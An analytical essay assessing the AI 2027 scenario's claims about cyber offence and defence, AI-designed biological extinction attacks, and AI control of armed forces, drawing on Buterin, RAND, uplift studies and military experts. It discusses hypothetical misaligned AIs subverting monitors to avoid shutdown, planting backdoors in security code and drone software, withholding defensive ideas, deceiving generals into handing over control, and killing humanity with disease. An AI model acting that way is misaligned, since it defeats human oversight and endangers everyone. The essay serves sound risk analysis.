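The offence-defence balance describes whether attacking or protecting is cheaper and easier. In software, people usually say that attackers have the advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to find them all. But a repair is permanent and protects everyone who installs it, and an attacker who uses a flaw risks revealing it.

Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. An attacker finds each one with probability *a*. The defender finds each with probability *d*, and repairs a share *r* of those it finds. If the two searches are independent, the attacker ends up with

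100 × *a* × (1 − *d* × *r*)

flaws that still work.

| Situation | *a* | *d* | *r* | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides search badly | 10% | 10% | 100% | 9 |
| Both sides search fairly well | 50% | 50% | 100% | 25 |
| Only the attacker searches very well | 99% | 10% | 100% | 89 |
| Both search very well, and repairs keep up | 99% | 99% | 100% | 1 |
| Both search very well, but the defender repairs 4% | 99% | 99% | 4% | 95 |

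When both sides improve together, the defender's position gets worse at first. It then gets much better, but only if repairs keep up. The table slightly overstates the defender's disadvantage, because two sides with similar tools tend to find the same flaws. More than 1,600 of the findings in Anthropic's ledger are duplicates. But the table also leaves out two things that add to the disadvantage: the flaws that programmers add with new code, and the old machines in hospitals and factories that may never get an update.

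Formal verification could remove the need to search for some kinds of flaw. Engineers write down exactly what a program must do, then prove mathematically that it always does so, and a computer checks the proof. In 2009 an Australian team did this for seL4, the core of a small operating system with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. It took them about 20 person-years, which is why few others have copied them. AI that can write long, machine-checked proofs in mathematics could greatly reduce that work.

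However, a proof covers only what the engineers wrote down. It doesn't help if they described the wrong behaviour, the chip has a fault, or an employee gives away a password.

### Buterin's case for defence

Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that the scenario gives the strongest AI enormous powers in cybersecurity, among other areas, while assuming that everyone else's defences stand still. Buterin expects cybersecurity to end up heavily favouring defence. If good bug-finding AI is available to everyone, developers will use it to find flaws in their software before releasing it. He also points to falling bug rates in the most carefully written software and to better ways of isolating programs from one another. His evidence on bug rates is weak because it comes from a survey he had an AI compile.

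Buterin accepts that some bugs will survive, because people often don't know exactly what they want a program to do and companies will prefer more features to better security where little is at stake. He argues that neither problem applies to the systems that keep people alive. He adds that if the scenario's 100 million superintelligent copies, thinking at 2,400 times human speed, can't write code without such bugs, then superintelligence is much weaker than AI 2027 supposes.

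Buterin admits that his view is more optimistic than that of most experts, and that an attacker with the only superintelligent bug finder would do well in the short term. AI 2027 is consistent with nearly all of this. Dean tentatively expects that during 2028 both countries will approach a limit that favours defence. But in the scenario humans lose control in about December 2027, so they need good defences during the transition. A slower timeline would greatly strengthen Buterin's case, because a superintelligence cannot use flaws that people repaired before it arrived.

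Even perfect defence would leave a second problem, because strong security protects whoever controls the system. In AI 2027, Agent-4 and Agent-5 run the defence, and Dean notes that by then AI might have written most of the security code in use, including backdoors for itself. Machine-checked proofs partly address this, because humans can check a proof with a small, simple program without trusting the AI that wrote it, provided they understand what it proves.

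### What hacking alone could decide

The most damaging cyberattacks so far have had limited effects on states. Around 2010 the Stuxnet program, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that was not connected to the internet. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, but engineers restored it within hours by switching equipment on by hand. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which Britain and the United States publicly blamed on Russia eight months later, cost companies around the world an estimated $10 billion.

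A superintelligence could attack many countries at once, and far more skilfully than human hackers. It might shut down banks, phone networks and power grids for weeks, which could kill many people. But it would need the same power grids to run its own computers until it had robots to maintain them. Even if nobody could trace the attack, the victim would have an obvious suspect, and a nuclear-armed victim might retaliate without proof. Some military equipment is also not connected to any network.

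Hacking could decide smaller but important contests. It could add months to one company's lead over another, or let an AI read officials' messages and learn whom to flatter and whom to avoid. An AI's most useful target might be the computers it runs on. Dean estimates that by December 2027 there is an 80% chance that OpenBrain's best model would be capable of running work on some of them without supervision, a 50% chance that it could take over a whole cluster, including the controls that switch it off, and a 30% chance that it could copy itself elsewhere.

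People could still cut the cables after an AI had taken over the cluster. In AI 2027, officials and OpenBrain agree in August 2027 to build an emergency system to shut down any data centre where something suspicious happens. Agent-5 subverts its monitors so that officials and OpenBrain never see a reason to use the system.

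## Biological weapons and human extinction

In AI 2027, Consensus-1 tolerates humans until mid-2030, when the areas they still control get in the way of its factories and solar panels. It then kills almost everyone with disease. Killing everyone is much harder than winning a war, and some people who accept the rest of the scenario for the sake of argument doubt this step.

### The attack in the story

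AI 2027 describes the attack in only a few sentences. Consensus-1 releases "a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities", waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones then kill the few people the infections missed, such as preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

Each stage of the attack removes a reason why epidemics normally leave survivors. When people see their neighbours falling ill, they stay at home, and governments close borders. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, American Samoa turned ships away and recorded no deaths, while Western Samoa let a ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. In the story, nobody falls ill until it is too late to isolate. The deaths then come within hours, so doctors have no time to find a treatment. Drones kill the people who had no contact with anyone.

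The attack comes after the takeover, so it only finishes off opponents who have already lost.

### Buterin's defences

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argues that disease would be unlikely to give the AI such a clean victory, mostly because of defences that engineers and doctors are already developing.

He starts with clean indoor air. Filters, better ventilation and UVC, a short-wave ultraviolet light that disables microbes, reduce the spread of airborne disease. They work whether or not anyone knows about an outbreak, so they are no less effective against a disease without symptoms.

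He wants to counter the silent spread with tests that show people within hours that they are infected, and with equipment that reads the genetic material in air or water and detects viruses nobody has seen before. PCR, the laboratory test familiar from Covid, can't detect such viruses because it only finds genetic sequences scientists already know.

Random testing would make an infection hard to hide. Suppose health services test random samples from 100,000 people around the world when one person in 10,000 is a carrier. They should find about ten carriers, and the chance of finding none is about one in 22,000. Only some 820,000 people would be infected by then, far short of nearly the whole population. But the tests have to recognise an unfamiliar agent, and somebody has to report the results honestly. Without such tests, an infection can spread unnoticed for decades, as HIV did before doctors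 recognised AIDS in 1981.

Buterin also expects fast countermeasures. He hopes for ways to strengthen the immune system that would be safer, more general and easier to make locally than the Covid vaccines. He suggests that an automatic process could eventually turn the discovery of a new pathogen into instructions for adjusting people's immune systems to fight it.

He guesses that better air would cut transmission fourfold, prompt warnings to infected people threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune system in the airways 1.5-fold. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5), and he gives a range of 10 to 20. Epidemiologists measure how easily a disease spreads by R₀, the number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Measles, among the most contagious diseases known,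 has an R₀ of roughly 12 to 18.

In the simplest model of an epidemic, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, *z*, satisfies

*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*),

where *R* is the number of people each case infects once the defences are in place. For a disease with an R₀ of 15, the results are:

| Reduction in transmission | *R* | Share of people infected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | Practically everyone |
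| 5-fold | 3 | 94% |
| 10-fold | 1.5 | 58% |
| 18-fold | 0.83 | Very few, because the outbreak dies out |

Buterin claims that his measures would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. That is true near the top of his range of estimates, which are guesses, but not at the bottom. The model also assumes that everyone mixes freely and that only one disease is spreading, while the scenario has a dozen biological agents. Even so, defences that fail to stop an epidemic could still prevent extinction. If they cut transmission 10-fold, about 3.4 billion people would never catch the disease.

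Buterin also objects that everyone else's defences against disease do not improve in AI 2027. The graphics that accompany the scenario show cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and nanobots as an emerging technology by 2030. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by then, he argues, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. He finds it implausible that people in such a world would lack a wearable device that makes and injects protection against new infections.

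He concedes that these defences would not cover insect-sized drones or mirror life, the reversed microbes that Safer-3 warns about in the other ending. He thinks neither could kill everyone suddenly, and that it is easier to see how people might defend against them. He also accepts that a biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous, but argues that an AI already in a powerful position might not attack if the attack would probably fail in part. Consensus-1 fits this argument because it waits until it is almost certain to win, though it might respond to better defences by waiting longer.

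### Who would install them

Governments have not shown much ability to prepare in this way. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises run for RAND, an American research institute, in which 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts had to respond to a global pandemic. In the scenario, someone had accidentally released an AI-generated virus, and states and other groups were racing to acquire similar weapons. The exercises exposed gaps in the government's ability to respond. In the LessWrong discussion of Buterin's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that even Covid had not led to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic.

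Buterin sets three conditions for his defences to work. Local authorities, not Consensus-1, must run physical security, including protection against disease. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all those authorities at once. It must also not control the news and social media so completely that nobody wants to prepare. In the race ending, Consensus-1 has captured governments and the media long before 2030, so at least two of these conditions are not met.

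Kokotajlo agreed that people would have the wearable devices if a friendly superintelligence were competing with the hostile ones. His main reply was that all the superintelligences in the story are hostile, and almost everyone developing advanced technology works with them. The superintelligences could cure cancer without hindering their own plans, while neglecting or sabotaging the defences that would stop an attack. He could imagine a messy war instead of a sudden strike, but he thought the AI would still win.

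Davidson wondered in the same discussion whether an AI could hold back defences without giving itself away. OpenBrain's employees want to survive, so they might ask the AI for the 50 most promising ways to protect people and ask human experts to draw up a separate list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the employees would have reason to suspect the AI and could train it not to withhold ideas.

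Kokotajlo replied with an analogy to OpenAI. Many people don't want the company to gain unaccountable power, and experts could easily list reforms that would prevent it. OpenAI has not adopted most of them, yet few people conclude that it is evil, because there is no agreement that it obviously should have. He expected Consensus-1 to fund many impressive defensive projects, but not the ones that would work. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought the analogy would fail if everyone at OpenBrain were pressing for defences, since OpenAI would probably give way to pressure from the government and most of society. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had imagined a company where the leaders trust the AI and only a few employees are worried. Davidson doubted that OpenBrain would go to so much trouble.

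Both sides' arguments depend on the kind of defence. A vaccine that an AI designs, or a warning network that runs on its software, is only as trustworthy as the AI. Anyone with a cheap particle counter can check whether an air filter works. People could also install filters and lamps before superintelligence arrives, when no hostile AI could interfere. Simple defences are therefore the hardest for Consensus-1 to sabotage secretly, though it could still persuade people they were not worth the money.

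### Could anyone disprove Demski's reply?

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski objected to Buterin's approach of taking the AI's methods one at a time and explaining how people might resist each. Demski thinks a hostile superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any people can think of, so showing how people could defeat the plan in the story proves little. Another reader added that writers choose disease because it is easy to imagine.

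Finding faults in particular plans cannot refute Demski's reply, because he can always answer that the AI would use a different one. Used that way, the reply is compatible with any evidence, so no evidence supports it. It applies equally well to a friendly superintelligence, which would presumably think of better defences than Buterin can.

Like the scenario's comparison with a stronger chess player, the claim still assumes that a winning plan exists, and people can test whether any plan for killing everyone would work.

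Researchers could assess whether an AI could cause human extinction by looking for requirements that every plan has to meet. Any plan must reach people who live far from everyone else and leave the AI with electricity and working computers afterwards. If an AI could not meet one of these requirements, ingenuity in the rest of its plan would not help.

They could also watch contests between strong AIs and prepared defenders. Demski's position becomes more plausible each time an AI succeeds by a method the defenders had not considered, as when Mythos Preview found the weakness in HAWK. It becomes less plausible when a defence survives everything AI tries, as the full AES cipher has so far. These contests are better evidence about software than about epidemics, because defenders can't let an AI practise on real populations.

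Demski also pointed out that in the scenario all the best AIs belong to one alliance, and the defensive technology would come from them. He thought Buterin's picture would need a world with many more competing AIs, and doubted that hundreds of companies would be enough, since they would train their models in similar ways on similar data. His argument is about who controls the defences, and evidence about rival AIs could count for or against it.

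### RAND's search for an extinction threat

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in May 2025, is the most direct attempt to find requirements that every plan for human extinction must meet. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

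They examined three routes. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes their conclusions on each.

| Route | What the AI would need | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Influence over the decision to launch, through a role that governments give it, deception or control of computer systems | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Disease | The means to create and spread pathogens, then to find and kill isolated survivors | Likelihood unknown, but "cannot rule out the possibility" |
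| Extreme global heating | Large-scale production of very powerful greenhouse gases, without anyone finding out in time | Could cause extinction, but it is unclear what AI would add |

Nuclear weapons would fail to cause extinction because people are too numerous and spread out. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but according to Vermeer, firing all of them would probably not produce as much ash as the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and could not contaminate all usable farmland. Heating the planet is physically possible, because some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. An AI would need a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic made each year but still a lot to hide.

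Disease is harder to assess because a very high death rate still leaves many people alive. If a pathogen infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them, more than 800,000 people would survive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 people, an attack would have to kill about 99.99995% of the population, and survivors in any community it missed would count toward the 4,000.

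Vermeer's team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone who caught them. They saw the main obstacle as communities isolating themselves once they realized what was happening. The AI would then have to find another way to infect or kill each isolated community, even though so many deaths would almost certainly have shut down the infrastructure the AI depended on.

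RAND's researchers concluded that on any route an AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without human maintenance.

Vermeer says an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, though he considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all of them.

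People sometimes cite the RAND study against AI 2027, but Consensus-1 meets all four of the study's conditions by mid-2030. It controls governments and factories, nobody with power suspects it, and its robots can maintain its computers. Its attack also avoids what the study considers the most important obstacle, since people who don't know about an epidemic have no reason to isolate themselves. Drones kill those who were isolated anyway. The study is therefore stronger evidence against an AI wiping out humanity early, from a data centre, than against it doing so after a takeover.

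After a takeover, an AI would not need a fast method, because an occupying power that controls food, medicine and weapons can kill a population over years. RAND's researchers looked for ways to kill everyone while people could still resist, and spent less time on what happens after they no longer can. They noted that a capable attacker might combine methods, which makes it risky to rule out extinction by ruling out each method separately.

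### How much AI helps people with biology

Nobody can test Consensus-1's plan, but researchers have measured how much current AI helps people do biology. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that general chatbots give more people access to specialist knowledge, including people who might misuse it, while specialised design tools may increase what skilled scientists can achieve.

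According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI expected in June 2025 that some of its next models would reach its own "high risk" level for biology, because they might help people with little or no scientific training make biological weapons. Trials since then have given mixed results.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners difficult biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Some beginners had only the internet, while others could also use several leading AI models from 2025. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. They also outperformed experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. The AI models often did better alone than with a beginner using them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite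 the models' safeguards.

In a real laboratory, the benefit was much smaller. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups, one with only the internet and one with AI as well. Over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on practical tasks needed for work with viruses. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

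So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. People with AI usually got further before they got stuck. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a small disadvantage to a 2.6-fold improvement. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Those with AI found the AI less useful as the weeks went on, partly because it often gave wrong answers on the harder tasks.

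The contrast between these studies supports the sceptics' view that laboratory work takes more than knowledge. But both studies used 2025 models, and AI companies' own assessments have become more worrying since. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

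In April 2026 Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview using outside experts and trials. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, more than a dozen experts gave the model's help a median rating of 2 out of 4. They regarded it as a "force multiplier" that saved considerable time but did not consistently produce new insights. It also struggled to tell workable approaches from unworkable ones and tended toward complicated methods.

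In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was still below the higher threshold, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic later placed Mythos 5.1 above the lower threshold and, with some uncertainty, below the higher one.

These are a company's judgements of its own products, and they rely heavily on the opinions of a few experts. If they are right, AI in 2026 already has something like the ability that evaluators find in Agent-3-mini in July 2027 of the scenario. AI may therefore have become able to help amateurs earlier than AI 2027 predicted.

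AI 2027 makes a much larger claim about Consensus-1, which would have to invent a dozen agents that spread to almost everyone without causing symptoms and become deadly on command. No known disease behaves like this, and none of these evaluations tests whether anyone could make one that did. Existing models are weakest at the skills this would require, which are coming up with original ideas and judging which of them will work. Even a much better designer would need the same time-consuming experiments that slow ordinary medical research, and could not openly test whether its agents spread through a city unnoticed.

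### Killing many, collapsing civilisation and killing everyone

Discussions of AI and disease often conflate three outcomes that differ greatly in how hard they are to achieve and how much evidence exists about them.

Killing many people requires the least capability. Natural epidemics have killed millions, and the evaluations are mainly relevant to this danger, because a person with a known pathogen and an AI adviser would not need a new kind of weapon. The danger does not depend on superintelligence or a hostile AI. Mass death would also be far from a takeover. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but most European kingdoms survived.

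To collapse civilisation, an attack would have to kill or disable so many people that power, food supplies and government stopped working. How long they stopped working would matter as much as how many people died. Modern cities depend on far more complicated supply chains than medieval ones did, so the survival of medieval kingdoms is only mildly reassuring. Neither the evaluations nor RAND's study shows how many deaths a modern economy could withstand. RAND's researchers warned that survivors of a collapse would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so extinction could follow later even if the original attack left a viable population.

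An AI that still relied on human engineers would also lose their support in a collapse, so it would have a strong reason to avoid a biological attack until it had enough robots to replace them.

Killing everyone is the only one of the three outcomes that humanity's numbers and geographic spread make much harder, and RAND's study addresses it directly. Current AI is far from having the control that killing everyone would require. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems could not cause humans to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown, none of which is a biological ability.

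## New weapons and control of armed forces

In AI 2027, AIs run both countries' armed forces for about two years before the attack that kills almost everyone. Officials hand over control in 2028 because the AI on each side tells them the enemy is building weapons too fast for humans to match.

AI 2027 makes two independent claims about weapons and armed forces. The first is that a superintelligence could turn ideas into weapons extremely fast. In the scenario, Agent-5 promises that within a few months it can produce weapons that resist anything China builds, and by 2029 both the United States and China have insect-sized drones and new missile interceptors. The second claim is that commanders on both sides would let machines attack without a person approving each strike.

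Steckler describes three ways an AI could get military power: taking over existing weapons, building its own, or inducing commanders to stand down.

### Taking over existing weapons

Steckler says that in the most common version of the story, the AI takes over drones and other systems that the military has already handed to AI. He thinks American forces are far from giving it that chance. They have more than 2 million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of combat aircraft and hundreds of warships. People operate nearly all of this equipment, guard it and keep it off the internet.

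As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Pilots still fly most of the drones the military calls AI-enabled, and someone has to switch on a small drone or load a larger one onto a catapult.

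He also points out how slowly armed forces replace equipment. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Pentagon used eight-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft in 1986 and was still flying it in 2025. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks that slow the adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as a case study.

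These examples mostly come from peacetime, and fear speeds up adoption. The Army gave up its horses soon after it entered the Second World War. Ukraine made very few attack drones at the start of 2022 and about two million drones of all kinds in 2024. Commanders say drones now cause up to 70–80% of casualties there, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that institutions, not technology, hold back the American military's use of AI. If so, a frightened government could remove much of the delay, and in AI 2027 Agent-5 creates that fear.

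### Military use of AI in 2026

Khursheed and Turner's *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* (August 2026) stresses how eagerly armed forces are integrating AI. Figures from 2026 support this point. The Pentagon has directed its forces to become "AI-first", according to GovAI. Its internal generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, opened 54 days after the order to build it. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) reports that about six months later the platform had 1.7 million active users, more than 42% of all defence personnel, who had created 100,000 custom AI agents. AI 2027 predicted that bureaucracy would slow the military's use of AI in late 2026, which underestimated how quickly it would adopt AI office software.

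Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, using AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan groups of strikes. The campaign lasted 38 days, an average of about 340 targets a day. Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, has since reported 5,000 targets in a single day, according to the defence website War on the Rocks.

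At that rate, the system produces a target every 17 seconds. If a person spent five minutes checking each one, a day's targets would take about 417 hours, or 52 people working eight-hour shifts. An army could easily assign that many people, so a person could still review every target. But five minutes may be too short to do more than approve the system's output.

Faster targeting did not bring victory against Iran, either. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that strategic air power failed there even with AI's help. Better targeting is a much smaller advantage than being able to make an enemy give in.

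The adoption figures mostly measure people using AI at a desk, which is very different from letting it fire weapons. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, April 2026) found that many uses of AI agents were still experimental and that the agents' effectiveness had been rather limited. War on the Rocks warns that without better policy, training and infrastructure, serious adoption will stay in a handful of offices.

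But an AI can still influence weapons it cannot control directly if it helps plan their use. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada whose job was to draft courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. Pilots cannot be hacked, but they fly where their orders send them. Steckler's evidence about crews, guards and offline equipment therefore shows that an AI could not seize these weapons remotely, but it is weaker evidence that an AI could not influence their use by helping to write the orders.

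Human crews limit what such orders can achieve. An AI planner could leave a base short of fuel or send ships to the wrong ocean, but it could hardly order an attack on Washington without someone questioning it. A warship that needs 300 sailors has 300 people who could notice a suspicious order. That protection weakens as machines replace crews.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Jamming is pushing armies towards autonomous weapons. A drone that takes instructions by radio becomes useless when the enemy blocks the signal, so engineers give it enough AI to finish the attack alone. Choussat (2026) compares this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics, and expects states to end up with a new class of weapon of mass destruction without deciding to build one. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises American forces to assume that most future operations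 will have poor connections or none.

Poor connections can both hinder and help an AI takeover. An AI in a data centre cannot command a drone it cannot reach. But a drone that works alone follows software written months earlier, and in AI 2027 an AI develops that software. A hidden instruction to ignore certain orders, or to attack on a certain date, would need no outside signal. Inspectors could look for it, but the AI would be much better at hiding it than they would be at finding it.

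People also have less detailed control over larger forces. Paul Scharre, a vice president at CNAS and former Army Ranger, told 80,000 Hours that armies divide into battalions and smaller units because one commander could not give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers. Machines could coordinate without such divisions. A human could give a swarm of 10,000 drones a goal but could not approve each drone's actions.

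Scharre thinks war could eventually become too fast for human thought, and that competition might force armies to hand control to machines. According to Rodriguez, Scharre expects this to take decades, whereas in AI 2027 it takes a few months. The timelines differ partly because Scharre pictures weapons improving gradually, while Agent-5 can redesign weapons, factories and training together. His estimate is still a useful warning because he knows military institutions well.

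### Depending on AI for defence

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, explains in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) why governments might hand over control to AI even if they saw the danger. Police need cars to catch criminals in cars. In the same way, programmers already need AI to repair flaws as fast as AI finds them, and people may soon need AI drones to protect them from other AI drones. Eventually, she argues, every army would depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run armies.

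She thinks this would be dangerous because developers would probably train all these systems in similar ways. If the American and Chinese systems were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments despite having different goals, as they do in AI 2027.

In Cotra's account, the armed forces could become dependent on AI even if the AI isn't hostile. If AI research sped up enough, a company a few months ahead could develop an AI that no other system could defend against, and the armed forces would then rely on that company alone. If the company had secretly trained its AI to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be full of double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and design weapons that threatened the American military.

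A small version of this dependence already exists. In September 2022 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellites, declined a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. Ukraine's army relied on Starlink and had no good substitute, but it stayed loyal to its government and kept fighting. Its dependence let Musk refuse to help with an attack, but an army would have to depend on a supplier far more before the supplier could order one.

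As protection, Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with outsiders checking both. One reader of her essay thought governments would more likely nationalise the companies, at least partly, which would move the danger to whoever ran the government.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an August 2026 post that Steckler quotes, Cotra describes a takeover in which AI agents first gain full control of an AI company, and then seize power through the governments and militaries that rely on its systems. Steckler doubts that the American military would ever rely on such systems so completely. Much of their disagreement is about timing, because Cotra writes about an army that has competed for years with other AI-run armies, and Steckler about one that still has to replace most of its equipment.

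### From an idea to a weapon in service

An AI that can't take over existing weapons might build its own. That takes four stages, and intelligence speeds some of them up much more than others.

| Stage | What takes time | What a superintelligence could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Finding a design that should work | Most of it, where simulations are reliable |
| Testing | Building prototypes, then flying or firing them | The number of tests, more than the length of each one |
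| Production | Tools, materials and skilled workers | Little, until it has its own factories and robots |
| Fielding | Transport, training, tactics and maintenance | Training, if the weapons need no operators |

Real programmes have taken anything from weeks to decades.

| Weapon | Work began | In use | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBU-28 "bunker buster" bomb | Early 1991 | February 1991 | Weeks |
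| Atomic bomb | 1942 | August 1945 | About 3 years |
| Polaris submarine missile | December 1956 | November 1960 | About 4 years |
| F-35 fighter | October 2001 | July 2015 | About 14 years |

Engineers developed the GBU-28 bomb quickly by making its casing from old artillery barrels and using an existing guidance system. They tested it only twice, and American aircraft dropped two on an Iraqi bunker just before the Gulf War ended. An AI could probably find many such combinations of existing parts, and they might be its best chance of delivering a useful weapon within months.

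The atomic bomb needed new science, but most of the effort went into production. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received about 4% of the Manhattan Project's money. More than four-fifths went to the plants that enriched uranium and made plutonium. The science has been in textbooks for decades, yet only nine countries have the bomb, because enriched uranium and precision equipment are hard to get, as the Modern War Institute points out. A better bomb design would not have removed that obstacle.

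The F-35 took about five years to reach its first flight and almost nine more before the Marine Corps declared it ready for combat. Faulty software caused part of the delay. An AI could have fixed the software much faster, but other problems appeared only in flight.

Even simple weapons can be hard to make in large numbers. In early 2022 the United States produced about 14,000 artillery shells a month. The Army wanted 100,000 a month by October 2025, but in mid-2025 it was making about 40,000. Raising output required new machines, explosives and buildings, though no new inventions. Advanced missiles are made even more slowly, at hundreds or thousands of each type a year, according to *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026).

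Drones in Ukraine show how fast all four stages can go when weapons are cheap and can be tested at the front. When jamming made radio control unreliable, Russian engineers began steering drones through a long fibre-optic cable. Russia used these drones in 2024, and both armies had large numbers of them within about a year. Existing commercial factories, mostly in China, supplied the parts.

This evidence suggests that the weapons in AI 2027 would take different amounts of time to develop. Better software for existing drones could arrive within weeks, and new drones built from available parts within months. Insect-sized drones would be harder to build. Bumblebees show that something so small can fly and navigate, and in 2025 a Chinese military university presented a drone about the size of a mosquito. But bees burn sugar, which holds nearly 20 times as much energy per kilogram as a lithium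 battery. A useful weapon of that size would need a much better power source, and then factories to make the weapon by the million.

Interceptors for intercontinental missiles would probably take longest, because they must hit a warhead travelling at about seven kilometres a second. The United States has tested its main defence against such missiles only about 20 times since 1999, and a little over half of the attempts succeeded. Tests have been infrequent largely because they are expensive. A government that feared for its survival could test every week, and an AI might learn more from each attempt, so development could go faster than it has over the past 25 years. Even so, making a new interceptor reliable within a few months of inventing it would be unprecedented.

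In AI 2027, Agent-5 promises new weapons around the middle of 2028 and both countries have them in 2029, which leaves little room for delay. But the generals give Agent-5 access to the military and its suppliers as soon as they believe the promise, before it has to deliver the weapons. If the weapons arrived two years late, Agent-5 would already have that access, though the generals might by then be less willing to trust it.

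### Getting commanders to stand down

An AI would need far fewer weapons if the armed forces did not resist. Steckler imagines it threatening, blackmailing or coaxing leaders into ordering their troops to stand down, or taking control of something so dangerous that nobody dares to fight, such as the American nuclear arsenal.

Armies have given up without losing a decisive battle. In August 2021 the Taliban captured nearly all of Afghanistan's provincial capitals in about ten days, although the government claimed to have around 300,000 soldiers and police. Taliban negotiators had spent more than a year offering local commanders money and safe passage, and the American withdrawal convinced many that resistance was hopeless. A superintelligence could negotiate with every commander at once, and would know a great deal about what each one wanted.

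Six months later, by contrast, most Ukrainian units fought, even though many foreign officials expected Kyiv to fall within days and Russia had prepared collaborators inside the country. The soldiers trusted their government and believed they had something to defend.

A leader's order may not be enough to control troops, either. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided confronting protesters, and lawmakers voted against the decree within about three hours. An AI that had won over a president or a few generals would still need thousands of people to carry out an order that looked wrong. Soldiers would more readily obey an order to stay in their barracks, since they could follow it without hurting anybody.

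In AI 2027, the generals think they are strengthening their forces. By the time anyone might want to resist, machines do the fighting, and the AIs never ask for surrender. This is the strongest reply to the evidence from Ukraine and South Korea, because drones have no conscience to appeal to. It also makes the third approach depend on the first two, because the generals must first have replaced their soldiers.

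### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons deter an attack because the victim could strike back. Submarines matter most, since enemies already know where the missile silos are. An AI could weaken deterrence by finding the submarines, intercepting their missiles or disrupting the order to launch.

The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warned that a state with superintelligence might gain weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. In Foreign Affairs that year, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani thought that nuclear deterrence would probably survive, because an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear forces at once while the rival found ways to hide and protect them.

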